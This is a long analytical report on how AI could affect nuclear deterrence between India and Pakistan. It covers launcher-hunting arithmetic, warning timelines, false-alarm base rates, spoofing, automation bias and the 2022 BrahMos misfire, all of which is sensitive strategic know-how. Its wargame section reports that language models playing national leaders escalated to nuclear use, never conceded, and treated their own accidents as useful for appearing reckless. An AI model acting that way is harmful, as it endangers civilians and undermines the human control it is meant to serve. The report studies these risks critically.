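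The best public account of India's sensors is *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) by Clary and Narang, two political scientists at American universities. It compares India's capabilities in 2003 and 2018. Over that period, the resolution of India's best imaging satellite improved from about 6 metres, enough to make out aircraft hangars, to 0.65 metres, enough to tell one type of missile from another. India also acquired radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, and drones that could reach almost any part of Pakistan.

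Clary and Narang describe how a single drone could circle over a suspected storage site and use radar that detects moving vehicles to follow every launcher that came out. Pakistan could defend the site with anti-aircraft missiles, but the missiles might give away the site's location.

Attempts to hunt mobile missiles have a poor record. Clary and Narang recount that in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made nearly 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews believed they had destroyed about 80 launchers, but they had probably hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel tankers, and may not have destroyed any launchers. In 2019 Clary and Narang judged that India's surveillance was probably more persistent than America's had been in 1991, though not enormously better. India has also had decades to study Pakistan's likely hiding places.

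Telling a launcher from a fuel tanker is a standard task for image-recognition software, so a similar hunt would probably go better today. It is much less clear how well the software would do against an opponent trying to fool it. The Indian army's signals model is the nearest public example, but it needs units to transmit, and a nuclear crew in hiding can stay off the radio.

### Destroying all of them

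An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy every launcher that could reach one of its cities. Suppose Pakistan has 30 such launchers and India has the same probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is p³⁰, which is about 4 per cent if p is 0.9 and about 74 per cent if p is 0.99.

Even a p of 0.9 is hard to achieve. It requires, for example, a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher and a 95 per cent chance of destroying it once found. AI mainly improves the chance of finding launchers. Firing more missiles at each target improves only the chance of destroying it, so if India can find just 90 per cent of the launchers, extra missiles cannot raise p above 0.9.

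The result also depends heavily on how the launchers are spread out and whether failures occur together. The numbers in these cases are also illustrative, except for 76, which is the number of Pakistani land-based launchers with a range above 300 km in SIPRI's 2026 estimate.

| Assumption | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate launchers, p = 0.9 | 3 | 4% |
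| 30 launchers in 5 garrisons of 6, and a 0.9 chance of destroying each garrison | 3 | 59% |
| 30 launchers, and an attack that destroys all of them 9 times in 10 and none otherwise | 3 | 90% |
| 30 separate launchers, p = 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 76 separate launchers, p = 0.99 | 0.8 | 47% |

An average of three launchers survive in each of the first three cases, but the chance of destroying every launcher ranges from 4 to 90 per cent. A general told only that the system is "90 per cent effective" would know very little about the chance of destroying them all.

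Pakistan's launchers are probably in garrisons most of the time, and outsiders can already find these garrisons without secret intelligence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) reports that commercial satellite images of army garrisons show what appear to be newer launchers. AI therefore adds little to a surprise attack on launchers in garrison, but would matter much more after they had left. This also gives Pakistan good reason to move them out early in a crisis.

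The all-or-nothing case is extreme, but AI could push an attack in that direction. If one software model identifies every target, a new type of camouflage net that hides one target from it may hide thirty. Cloud over a province or jamming of a satellite link could also make many strikes fail together. For a given average success rate, such shared failures make it more likely that the attack destroys the whole force, but also more likely that nearly all of it survives. India couldn't easily predict which outcome it would get.

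Decoys are probably Pakistan's cheapest defence against surveillance. Clary and Narang quote a 2001 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that called a missile launcher "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig". If Pakistan mixed 60 convincing decoys with 30 real launchers, India would need 180 warheads to aim two at each, almost its entire estimated arsenal. India could reduce that number by using better software to identify the decoys, but Pakistan could then make them more convincing.

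Tunnels also help because satellites can't see what is inside them, although they are hard to dig in secret. An attacker might use several warheads to close the entrances of an empty tunnel, which Clary and Narang call a "warhead sponge". But Pakistan could have dozens of launchers trapped at once if an attack collapsed the entrances of a full tunnel.

Clary and Narang found that Pakistan's nuclear-capable planes normally flew from four airfields but could spread out to dozens of others in a crisis. They estimated that India might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying the planes, unless it knew where almost every one was.

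Missile defence could in theory stop a few missiles that survive a first strike. In one of Clary and Narang's scenarios, India destroys 90 per cent of Pakistan's long-range missiles and tries to shoot down the remaining five. If each attempt had an 80 per cent chance of success, an illustrative figure, India would have about a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five.

### Does India want to do this?

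Clary and Narang argued that India's new missiles and sensors "most likely" came from a deliberate search for counterforce options. They thought the Nasr, Pakistan's short-range battlefield missile, gave India a motive. If Pakistan fired one at Indian tanks, India could destroy Pakistani cities, which many people doubt it would do, or reply on a small scale and leave Pakistan's long-range missiles intact. Disarming Pakistan might look better than either response.

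Their evidence includes statements by former senior Indian officials. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in a 2016 book of a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy launch was imminent. Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former head of the Strategic Forces Command, went further in 2019, calling for surveillance that could track Pakistan's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather, so that India could destroy them.

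Rajesh Rajagopalan, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University, makes the strongest Indian rebuttal in *India and Counterforce* (2020). He points out that Menon defends no first use in the same book and in later interviews. He adds that retired officers' calls for a new doctrine are evidence that India still has the old one. He counts at least 20 official statements of the pledge over a decade, including one by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in November 2018.

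He also offers more ordinary explanations for the equipment. After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, India brought forward the launch of one radar satellite to watch for terrorists. Its missile defences would cover Delhi and perhaps one or two other cities. That would protect the leaders who have to order retaliation but leave Pakistan plenty of other targets.

Rajagopalan is right that none of this proves a decision to change doctrine. His point about the satellite is weaker, because a satellite that India bought to watch militants can also photograph a missile garrison. Official statements can't show what India intends, since it would probably repeat its no-first-use pledge even if it privately planned to break it.

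His best argument is that India had too few missiles for a first strike. He counts all of Pakistan's medium-range missiles and half of its short-range ones as targets, assigns two or three Indian missiles to each, and sets aside 20 for China. India would then have needed 110 to 251 missiles, depending on the source for Pakistan's forces, but it had 54 to 60.

India's arsenal has since grown and, by SIPRI's figures, is now larger than Pakistan's, but a rough update of his test gives the same result. Pakistan's 76 longer-range launchers and half of its 50 short-range ones make 101 targets. Two weapons for each target, plus 20 for China, would require 222 warheads, and India has about 190 in all. The test assumes that every launcher is a separate target, so it is of little use for judging an attack on full garrisons.

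It also leaves out conventional missiles. Clary and Narang thought India would have to use nuclear weapons, partly because its intelligence was so imprecise that only a nuclear blast would make up for the error. AI surveillance could weaken that reason by making tracking more precise. A conventional attack on Pakistan's launchers would not break India's no-first-use pledge or use up any Indian warheads.

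This makes India's planned bunker-buster missile more important than another statement by a retired general. CISS (2025) sees the missile as a sign of "counterforce preemptive aspirations" and a threat to Pakistan's underground sites. The missile could serve that purpose, but armies also want to destroy ordinary command bunkers, so the weapon alone doesn't show whether India plans a preemptive strike on nuclear forces.

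Other Pakistani writers rely more on statements by Indian officials. Zafar Khan, who runs a think tank in Quetta and is not the Khan quoted earlier, told the CISS conference that India was exploring counterforce and that AI could increase the temptation to strike first. He cited Menon but did not mention the defence of no first use that Rajagopalan found in the same book. In a blog post for CISS, the independent analyst Saima Sial cites a 2019 remark by India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, that India's no-first-use pledge was "subject to circumstances". Singh was in office when he said this, so Rajagopalan's objection about retired officials does not apply.

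Some of the later evidence points away from a first strike. CISS (2026) reports that India has brought a third missile submarine into service, and expresses concern that a more deployed Indian force will push Pakistan to follow. But it acknowledges that submarines are mainly useful for surviving an attack and retaliating. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes Indian planners as moving since May 2025 towards deeper air strikes that use AI-assisted targeting but stay below the nuclear threshold.

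India probably wants more options against Pakistan's nuclear forces than its public doctrine suggests. No good public evidence shows that India has decided to strike first or could do so successfully. Clary and Narang themselves doubted that such a strike would succeed.

### Is doubt enough to prevent an attack?

Sethi doesn't expect AI to destroy deterrence, because she argues that no attacker can be certain a first strike would disarm the other side, and the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter. Her paper is about nuclear-armed states in general, but the arithmetic supports her argument in the case of an Indian strike on Pakistan. Even if India had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 30 survived, and one could be enough to destroy the centre of an Indian city. An Indian prime minister also couldn't know that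 the odds were that good, because nobody can rehearse the attack on Pakistan's real launchers.

But a Pakistani general looking at the same calculation sees a 74 per cent chance of losing all 30. India's doubts may be enough to stop it from attacking, but he can't see those doubts and has to plan for the possibility that India is overconfident.

Sethi writes that the mere perception of a rival's advantage in AI could push a country towards pre-emption, and quotes a 2018 RAND paper's warning that AI might work "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Such fears have had consequences before. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a breakthrough that would blunt its deterrent, and that an arms race followed.

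The effects in Pakistan so far look more modest. Clary and Narang cited estimates that the country might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates about 170, unchanged since 2023. The steady count fits Akhtar's claim that Pakistan is trying to protect its weapons more than to increase their number, although a shortage of money or nuclear material could also explain it.

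Sethi's reply works well when the alternative to attacking is peace, but it is weakest late in a crisis. Suppose Indian leaders become convinced that Pakistan is about to fire 30 missiles. An attack with a 0.9 probability of destroying each missile would leave three on average. Indian leaders might then attack to face three missiles instead of 30, even though they expected retaliation. This is Menon's grey area, and they could enter it by mistake if they misread a Pakistani precaution as preparation for a launch.

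### Submarines

The sensors that find trucks mostly don't work on submarines. Sea water blocks radar and soon absorbs light, so a satellite can't follow a submarine at depth. Navies mainly listen for submarines with sonar. AI could help pick a faint engine noise out of the sounds of ships, waves and whales, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it.

The area to search is also much larger for a submarine, which does not have to follow roads. After a day unheard, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 240 km of its last known position, an area of about 180,000 km² if there is no land in the way.

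Public claims that AI will make missile submarines detectable are still forecasts. Sethi writes only that people have "envisaged" using AI to track them in the deep ocean. Zafar Khan told the CISS conference that they may become detectable as the technology matures, but that countries could also develop countermeasures. Neither describes a trial or an operation in which AI found a submarine. Navies keep their detection abilities secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody can do it.

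For now, the question concerns India's submarines more than Pakistan's. Pakistan tested a submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, in 2017, with a stated range of 450 km. Clary and Narang note that no major Indian city is within range of Pakistani waters, so a submarine carrying the missile would have to leave the safety of its own coast to strike one. Most of Pakistan's submarines would be in port in peacetime, where India could find them without AI. Because the same submarines also carry conventional weapons, India might attack them there early in a conventional war.

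## Would AI in warning and decision support buy time or cause false alarms?

A government that fears losing its launchers wants to know of an attack as early as possible. A missile launched from Sargodha would hit New Delhi in about eight minutes, or five on a flatter path. AI looks useful here because it can sort radar data faster than an officer can, but how much it would help depends on which steps take up those minutes.

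### Five minutes, step by step

Mian and colleagues modelled a missile fired from Sargodha at New Delhi on a flattened path. They placed the Indian radar, a Green Pine of the type India had bought from Israel, at Ambala air base, 437 km from the launch site. At that distance the curve of the Earth hides the missile at first. They also assumed that the radar can't use the lowest 3 degrees of sky, where echoes from the ground interfere. The missile comes into view 87 seconds after launch, at a height of about 30 km.

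The radar then has to follow the missile for about 20 seconds to establish that it is heading for a target in India. A launch alone proves little, because both countries test missiles. That leaves roughly 190 seconds for everything else.

Neither government publishes its procedure for those 190 seconds. The times in the last three rows of this table are therefore assumptions, and they are shorter than in American or Russian practice.

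| Step | Seconds after launch | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0–87 | No. The missile is out of the radar's view |
| Classification | 87–110 | A little. The radar still needs several readings to plot a path |
| Reporting | 110–140 | Yes, though an ordinary automatic data link could do the same |
| Leaders' conference | 140–240 | Only by giving leaders less to discuss |
| Order | 240–300 | Slightly. Crews still have to check the codes |

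If AI cut classification to 10 seconds and reporting to 5, leaders would have 138 seconds to decide instead of 100. The extra 38 seconds would be worth having, but leaders would still have too little time to deliberate.

American and Russian procedures give leaders only minutes to decide whether to launch. According to a reconstruction that Mian and colleagues cite, the US warning centre has about three minutes to judge whether an alarm is real, and the president and his advisers then have about ten to decide. Sending the order takes two minutes and launching the missiles takes three. Russian leaders have three minutes to decide, but their missiles may need up to eight to leave their silos.

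If India took as long as the United States to send an order and launch, those steps would take five minutes. With 110 seconds for detection and classification, the total is 410 seconds, but the incoming missile lands after 300. India could not fire the threatened weapons in time even if its leaders decided instantly. On an ordinary eight-minute path, they would have about 70 seconds to decide. A missile that was ready to go could leave faster, so these estimates depend heavily on whether some Indian weapons need only seconds or minutes, as former Indian officials claim.

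### What newer sensors change

A more powerful radar would not help much. Mian and colleagues estimated that the radar they assumed could already detect a whole missile from the side at more than 2,000 km if nothing blocked its view. To detect the missile earlier, the radar would have to be closer or higher.

By the same geometry, a radar near the border, about 200 km from Sargodha, would detect the missile at a height of roughly 14 km, which might save half a minute. But the radar would also be an easy target early in a conventional war, and its sudden loss could be mistaken for the start of a more serious attack.

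Satellites look down from above, so the horizon doesn't block their view. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust once the missile has risen above the clouds, half a minute to a minute after launch. In 2003 neither country had one. Mian and colleagues thought such a satellite would give half a minute to a minute more warning than radar. In *When early warning is no warning*, a newspaper version of the same work, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) claimed that it would give no earlier warning than radar, although the times in that article still imply a gain of about half a minute.

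Even a perfect sensor, which recognised an attack at the moment of ignition, could save no more than the 110 seconds now spent on detection and classification, and the whole flight would still last five minutes.

### What would leaders do with a warning?

Mian and colleagues thought a government would have to choose in advance between two responses to a warning. It could wait for the missile to land and then decide what to do, or it could launch on warning.

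The danger of a false alarm depends more on whether a government intends to launch on warning than on the quality of the software. A government that intends to launch on warning could start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. If it intends to wait for an explosion before retaliating, a false alarm is frightening but not very dangerous, because no explosion follows.

India's no-first-use pledge is a reason to wait rather than fire nuclear weapons on warning. The attack might be conventional, or there might be no attack, and better software could not determine whether a dual-capable missile was carrying a nuclear warhead.

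A government can also pass the warning to its missile defences. Mian and colleagues accepted that interceptors without nuclear warheads would probably have to fire automatically. They added in the 2004 article that the other side's radar might mistake the interceptors for an attack. They concluded that India and Pakistan should agree not to build early-warning systems.

That conclusion follows if warning leads to launch on warning, and Mian and colleagues thought military organisations tend to push leaders towards such a policy once the equipment exists. The conclusion is weaker for a country that would use the warning only to send a leader to shelter or tell a deputy to stand by, since both make waiting easier.

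### The case for AI

Software is good at sorting large numbers of routine signals, and warning systems produce many of them. According to figures collected by Mian and colleagues, American systems gave an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year between 1977 and 1984, or about seven a day. About 5 per cent needed further analysis. Over the years, the causes of such warnings included flocks of geese and the rising moon.

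Software could also catch contradictions. In 1980, the American warning centre had satellite and radar indications of an attack, but the ground station operators said their sensors had reported nothing. The centre was supposed to reach a judgement in three minutes and took eight, as long as a missile on an ordinary trajectory would take to fly from Sargodha to Delhi. A fairly simple program that compared the warning display with the raw sensor data could have found the mismatch almost at once.

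AI could also reduce errors by improving how radar signals are classified. Every radar operator has to choose between a sensitive setting, which misses little but reacts to noise, and a strict one, which reacts less to noise but misses more. Software that weighs the speed, height and shape of a track together can reduce both kinds of error. The gain is smaller for ballistic missiles, because a speed of 3 km per second already distinguishes them from birds. Rockets launched for peaceful purposes are harder to distinguish from missiles. In 1995 Russia's system detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before anyone established what it was.

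AI is most likely to buy time if it is used before a launch. Software that checks satellite images for activity at missile garrisons could give leaders hours or days of notice of a change, or reassure them that nothing is changing. An Indian prime minister who knows that Pakistan's launchers were all in their sheds that morning has good reason to doubt an alarm that afternoon. But the same surveillance would make Pakistan more afraid of losing those launchers.

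In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer list better awareness and faster, better-informed decisions among the benefits that armed forces expect from AI. They also warn that faster systems may push leaders to react faster. Time saved on paperwork can give leaders longer to think, or the general staff can shorten the deadline for a decision by the same amount.

### How often would an alarm be real?

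Even a very good warning system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. In an illustrative case, the chance of a real attack on a given day in a crisis is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. An alarm here is a warning that survives all the checks and reaches the leaders, so alarms are much rarer than the seven warnings a day in the American figures.

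In a million such days, an attack would come on 100, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. About 9 per cent of all alarms (99 of 1,099) would therefore be genuine.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 50% |
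| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1% |

Even if AI cut false alarms tenfold, an alarm would still be no more likely to be real than false. Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change that likelihood.

In the fourth row, an attack is ten times more likely, so the same alarm from the same system is much more likely to be real. But nobody knows the real chance of an attack on any given day, so two advisers with identical data could reasonably disagree about whether to believe an alarm. A crisis would probably also bring more false alarms, because both sides would be jamming radars, moving missiles and flying more aircraft and drones.

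Adding a second sensor can help far more than improving the software on the first. If a radar and a satellite each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. An alarm from both is then about 99 per cent likely to be genuine. But if just 1 in 20 of the radar's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm from the satellite, that likelihood drops to about 66 per cent.

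Mian and colleagues describe how such a shared cause nearly arose in January 1968. The United States kept a B-52 bomber in the air over its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to check whether the radar was intact if contact with it was lost. The bomber crashed nearby. If it had hit the radar, the American command would have lost contact with both at once and might have mistaken this for a Soviet attack.

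AI could create a similar problem through data fusion. If one model interprets both radar and satellite data, a single error in the model can make two sensors appear to agree.

### The case against AI

Neither India nor Pakistan has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so software has no real examples to learn from. Engineers would have to train it on test flights, conventional missiles and simulations. Missile tests happen on known ranges, in peacetime and often after an announcement, so conditions in a real attack would be very different. Chernavskikh and Palayer list brittleness among AI's main weaknesses, meaning that a system can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

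The shortage of examples also distorts the model's confidence figure. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), who have both worked or studied at universities in Islamabad, worry about an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is 94 per cent probable and can't find out why. That number could be badly wrong even if the model works as designed. Suppose engineers trained it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. A reading of 94 per cent then means the signal is about 16 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000 before the signal arrived, the correct probability afterwards is about 0.16 per cent.

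Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need an estimate of how likely an attack is, which is a political judgement. An official reading "94 per cent" would have to know that somebody had made that estimate, and when.

#### Spoofing

An attacker can also spoof AI by feeding it false data. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that such interference could cause critical errors in judging threats. Most discussion of spoofing in South Asia leaves out who would want to do it. Pakistan has strong reasons to hide a real attack from Indian radars but almost no reason to fake one, since a successful fake might provoke an Indian missile strike. India has the same incentives towards Pakistan. False data is more likely to come from a third party that wants a war, or from an ordinary attempt to confuse conventional air defences, if the false tracks spread into a network that nuclear commanders also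 use.

Anum Khan of CISS imagines a different kind of deception in Global Security Review's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence Stability between India and Pakistan*. One night in 2028, an Indian commander gets a message that appears to come from a superior, saying Pakistan has struck first. He has no time to check, and India launches on warning. It later turns out that generative AI (software that produces text, sound or images) inside India's nuclear command wrote the message. In a second version, the commander calls his headquarters, and the Indian prime minister calls his Pakistani counterpart, who says the report is false.

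In India, only the Political Council may authorise nuclear use, and a genuine order should carry codes that a forged message would lack. The first version could therefore happen only if someone had connected the text generator to the system that issues valid orders, and there is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has done this. In the second version, the denial over the hotline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Pakistani prime minister who had ordered an attack would deny it too. The commander's call to his own headquarters would have been enough to expose the forgery, and it does not depend on trusting Pakistan.

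#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement. The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence on 26 September 1983. He correctly reported a malfunction, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could overrule the system because he understood how it worked and how it could fail, and that an official using an opaque AI model would lack this knowledge.

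The comparison is fair, but Petrov also had more time. American land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. An Indian or Pakistani officer with the same doubts would have a few minutes, and perhaps no second sensor to wait for.

Better software could make automation bias worse. Officers get used to checking alarms when false ones come every week, but may forget how if one comes only every ten years, a problem that Chernavskikh and Palayer call "deskilling". The total risk depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each one. Suppose, again as an illustration, that leaders would act on 1 in 100 false alarms from a crude system. If AI removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but leaders act on 15 in 100 of the rest because they have come to trust the machine, the total risk rises by half.

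Nobody has measured these numbers for nuclear warning, and the effect could easily be the opposite. But a low false-alarm rate in a laboratory isn't enough to show that an AI warning system is safe.

Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" design, in which odd data makes the system slow down instead of raising a faster alarm. When a missile's flight lasts five minutes, a short delay uses up all the available time, so this amounts to waiting for the missile to land. The design would suit a government that expects to be able to retaliate afterwards, but one that plans to launch on warning would probably switch it off.

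### The missile that India fired by accident

The accidental Indian launch of 9 March 2022 is the closest South Asia has come to a real test of missile warning. *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan* reports that the missile flew about 200 km from Sirsa before it fell near Mian Channu in Pakistani Punjab. At the average speed Pakistani officers measured over their territory, the flight would take about six minutes, or longer if the launch site was near Ambala.

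Pakistan's radars tracked the missile but could not show why it had been launched, and India did not call on the military hotline. Pakistan lodged a protest the next day. On 11 March India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

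India changed its explanation in August 2022. The air force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). Pakistan rejected the finding and demanded a joint investigation. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, the Indian government told a court how serious the misfire could have been.

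The details came out two years after the launch, when the air force had to defend its decision in the Delhi High Court. Negi (2024), in *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*, reports the air force's statement that the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* says that a convoy was taking the missiles out for an inspection, and that its commander had failed to make sure crews disconnected all the missiles. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* adds that the inquiry heard 16 witnesses and held three members of the combat team responsible.

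Kazmi, in a study for CISS in Islamabad, doesn't believe this and concludes that India most likely fired the missile at Pakistan deliberately. She notes that one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court claiming that the air force had blamed him unfairly. India's shifting story does deserve suspicion, but Sharma could be right about his own case and the launch could still have been an accident. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and it is hard to see what India gained from the embarrassment. An accident remains the more likely explanation, even if the air force spared senior officers who shared the blame.

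#### Would AI have helped?

On the Indian side, AI probably would not have helped prevent the launch, which happened because someone failed to unplug a cable. A checklist that people followed would have prevented it, and a simple switch that blocked firing during transport might have too.

AI might have helped a little on the Pakistani side. Software could have compared the missile's speed and height with those of known Indian weapons, identified it as a probable BrahMos, and predicted roughly where it would land. Pakistan would have known within a minute or so that a single missile was heading for an unimportant part of Punjab, which would have been reassuring.

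AI could not have shown Pakistan whether the missile carried a warhead or whether anyone had meant to fire it. It might even have classified the accidental launch as deliberate. If a model had been trained on Indian test flights and simulated attacks, its training data would have included missiles that stayed on the range and missiles that crossed the border to hit a target, but none that crossed by mistake.

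Pakistani officers also knew that the two countries were at peace, that only one missile was coming and that nothing followed it. In the false-alarm example, this is like starting with a very low chance of attack. The same missile on 10 May 2025, when both sides were firing missiles at air bases, would have looked like one more deliberate strike. A telephone call from India would have explained it better than any software, if Pakistan had believed the caller.

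### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Nazir and Imtiaz support their argument with an experiment from early 2026 in which three AI models played national leaders. Their summary claims more than the original paper does. They write that the models never chose de-escalation under acute pressure, and that the research "proved" that AI systems don't observe the nuclear taboo, the long-standing reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

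In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three large language models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. He is the paper's only author, although Nazir and Imtiaz credit a team. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the Cold War.

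On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose the one it would actually take, without seeing the other side's choice. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change.

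| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Games with at least some use of tactical nuclear weapons | 95% |
| Games that reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% |
| Times a side reached full-scale nuclear war | 3 |
| Of these, deliberate choices | 1 (Gemini) |
| Choices of any of the eight options for concession or surrender | 0 |
| Choices of "Return to Start Line", the mildest option used | 45 (6.9%) |

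The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never conceded anything. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated a quarter of the time. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as a partial exception on the nuclear taboo because it kept trying to limit its strikes to military targets.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. Twelve games had a deadline that would settle the crisis, and 9 had none. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its 4 games without a deadline and 6 of its 8 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This looks alarming for South Asia, where leaders would have a few minutes to decide.

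But the deadline was a turn number, such as turn 15, after which the losing side could not recover. No model had to answer faster. The result is about fear of final defeat, which is closer to Pakistan's position in a losing ground war than to a radar alarm. Payne also notes that the deadline games had different stories from the others, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. With 4 games in one group and 8 in the other, chance may also have affected the result.

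#### Does it transfer?

Some of the models' aggression came from their instructions. One of the two leaders' profiles described him as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Both points reappeared in the models' explanations for escalating. Every game also ended with a winner, who either gained territory or made the opponent collapse, whereas a human leader who wins such a conflict may have lost several cities.

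No people played the same game, so it is unknown how much more readily the models used nuclear weapons than humans would have. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues, who had earlier compared language models with human experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. That finding supports his general concern, though it comes from older models and a different scenario.

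The biggest gap between Payne's experiment and decision support is that his models make the decisions instead of advising a person who does. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that his scenarios are "deliberately artificial". A prime minister with an aggressive AI adviser could ignore it, ask a general, or remember Hiroshima, but could also follow its advice out of automation bias. The experiment can't show which would happen, because no human leader took part. It also has little bearing on software that labels radar tracks, a different kind of program with a much narrower job.

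The accidents may be more relevant to South Asia than the nuclear totals. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one, and the other side had no way to tell it from a deliberate attack. In some cases the model treated its own accident as an advantage, reasoning that the opponent would now think it more reckless. India had a much stronger reason to explain its accidental missile launch in March 2022, but still took two days to do so.

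The results also suggest that an AI adviser's recommendations could change with how a staff officer words the question, which would matter if India's or Pakistan's forces used language models for decision support, even in conventional war. A better test of AI in nuclear warning would show human officers the same ambiguous radar track, give half of them an AI assessment as well, and count how many in each group recommend firing.

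## How could AI in conventional fighting lead to nuclear escalation?

A conventional war between India and Pakistan could turn nuclear through a leader's decision to escalate, a misunderstanding or an accident. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, takes these three categories from a RAND study. Deliberate escalation is a decision to cross a line, and it is the only kind that threats can deter. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts on purpose but doesn't realise that the other will see the act as crossing a line. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event, such as a technical failure or a strike on the wrong target.

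McClafferty, of the British think tank BASIC, interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. She concludes that escalation in May 2025 was mainly deliberate, although the other two risks were also present. Most concern about AI in conventional forces relates to those two risks.

### More strikes before leaders can reassess

If AI lets an army find targets faster, its commanders may fire more missiles in the first few hours. The other side could take this for the start of a major campaign and hit back hard before the first government has judged the effect of its own strikes. Khan warns that escalation in such an exchange could outpace political leaders' ability to step in. South Asian Voices warns that a single false positive could trigger retaliation "at machine speed". It also quotes Indian Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, who said in June 2025 that whoever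 observes, decides and acts fastest will win future wars.

How many more strikes AI allows between political reviews depends on whether strike teams may choose their own targets. For example, if ministers review the war every six hours and three teams each need two hours to prepare a strike, the teams can launch 9 strikes between reviews. If AI cuts preparation to 20 minutes and the teams choose their own targets, they can launch 54. If they must keep to a list of 11 targets approved by ministers, faster preparation only lets them finish the list sooner.

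Indian leaders seem to have kept control of the target list in May 2025. According to Christopher Clary's reconstruction, *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), India hit nine sites on 7 May, air-defence radars on 8 and 9 May, and at least 11 sites on the night of 9–10 May. Indian commanders spoke of an "escalation control mechanism" that covered all three services. AI may have shortened the "kill chain", as the Indian army says, but only within rounds of fighting that politicians started and stopped.

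Delegation is therefore the least likely step in this route, since leaders would have to stop approving targets one by one. Some weapons already encourage this. India used Harop drones, which home in on transmitting radars, so an officer can approve a hunt for radars in an area without choosing a particular one. If AI made large numbers of such drones easy to use, approving types of target could become normal.

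Speed in one crisis also affects what leaders do in the next. Kumar recounts in *After Operation Sindoor, all eyes on the BrahMos missile* that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said his forces had planned to attack at 4:30 am on 10 May, but Indian missiles arrived first. Indian officials dispute this, saying Pakistani missiles were already attacking air bases from 1:40 am. If Sharif is right, Pakistan's generals have a good reason to attack earlier next time.

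### A conventional strike that looks nuclear

Entanglement could also turn a conventional strike into a nuclear crisis. For example, India might fire a conventional missile at a Pakistani base close to a nuclear headquarters. If Pakistani officers couldn't tell what warhead it carried, or whether it was the first of many aimed at their nuclear forces, they might prepare to use nuclear weapons while they still could. AI could make such a strike more likely, because software that ranks bases by military value would not exclude one for being beside a nuclear headquarters unless somebody had programmed it to.

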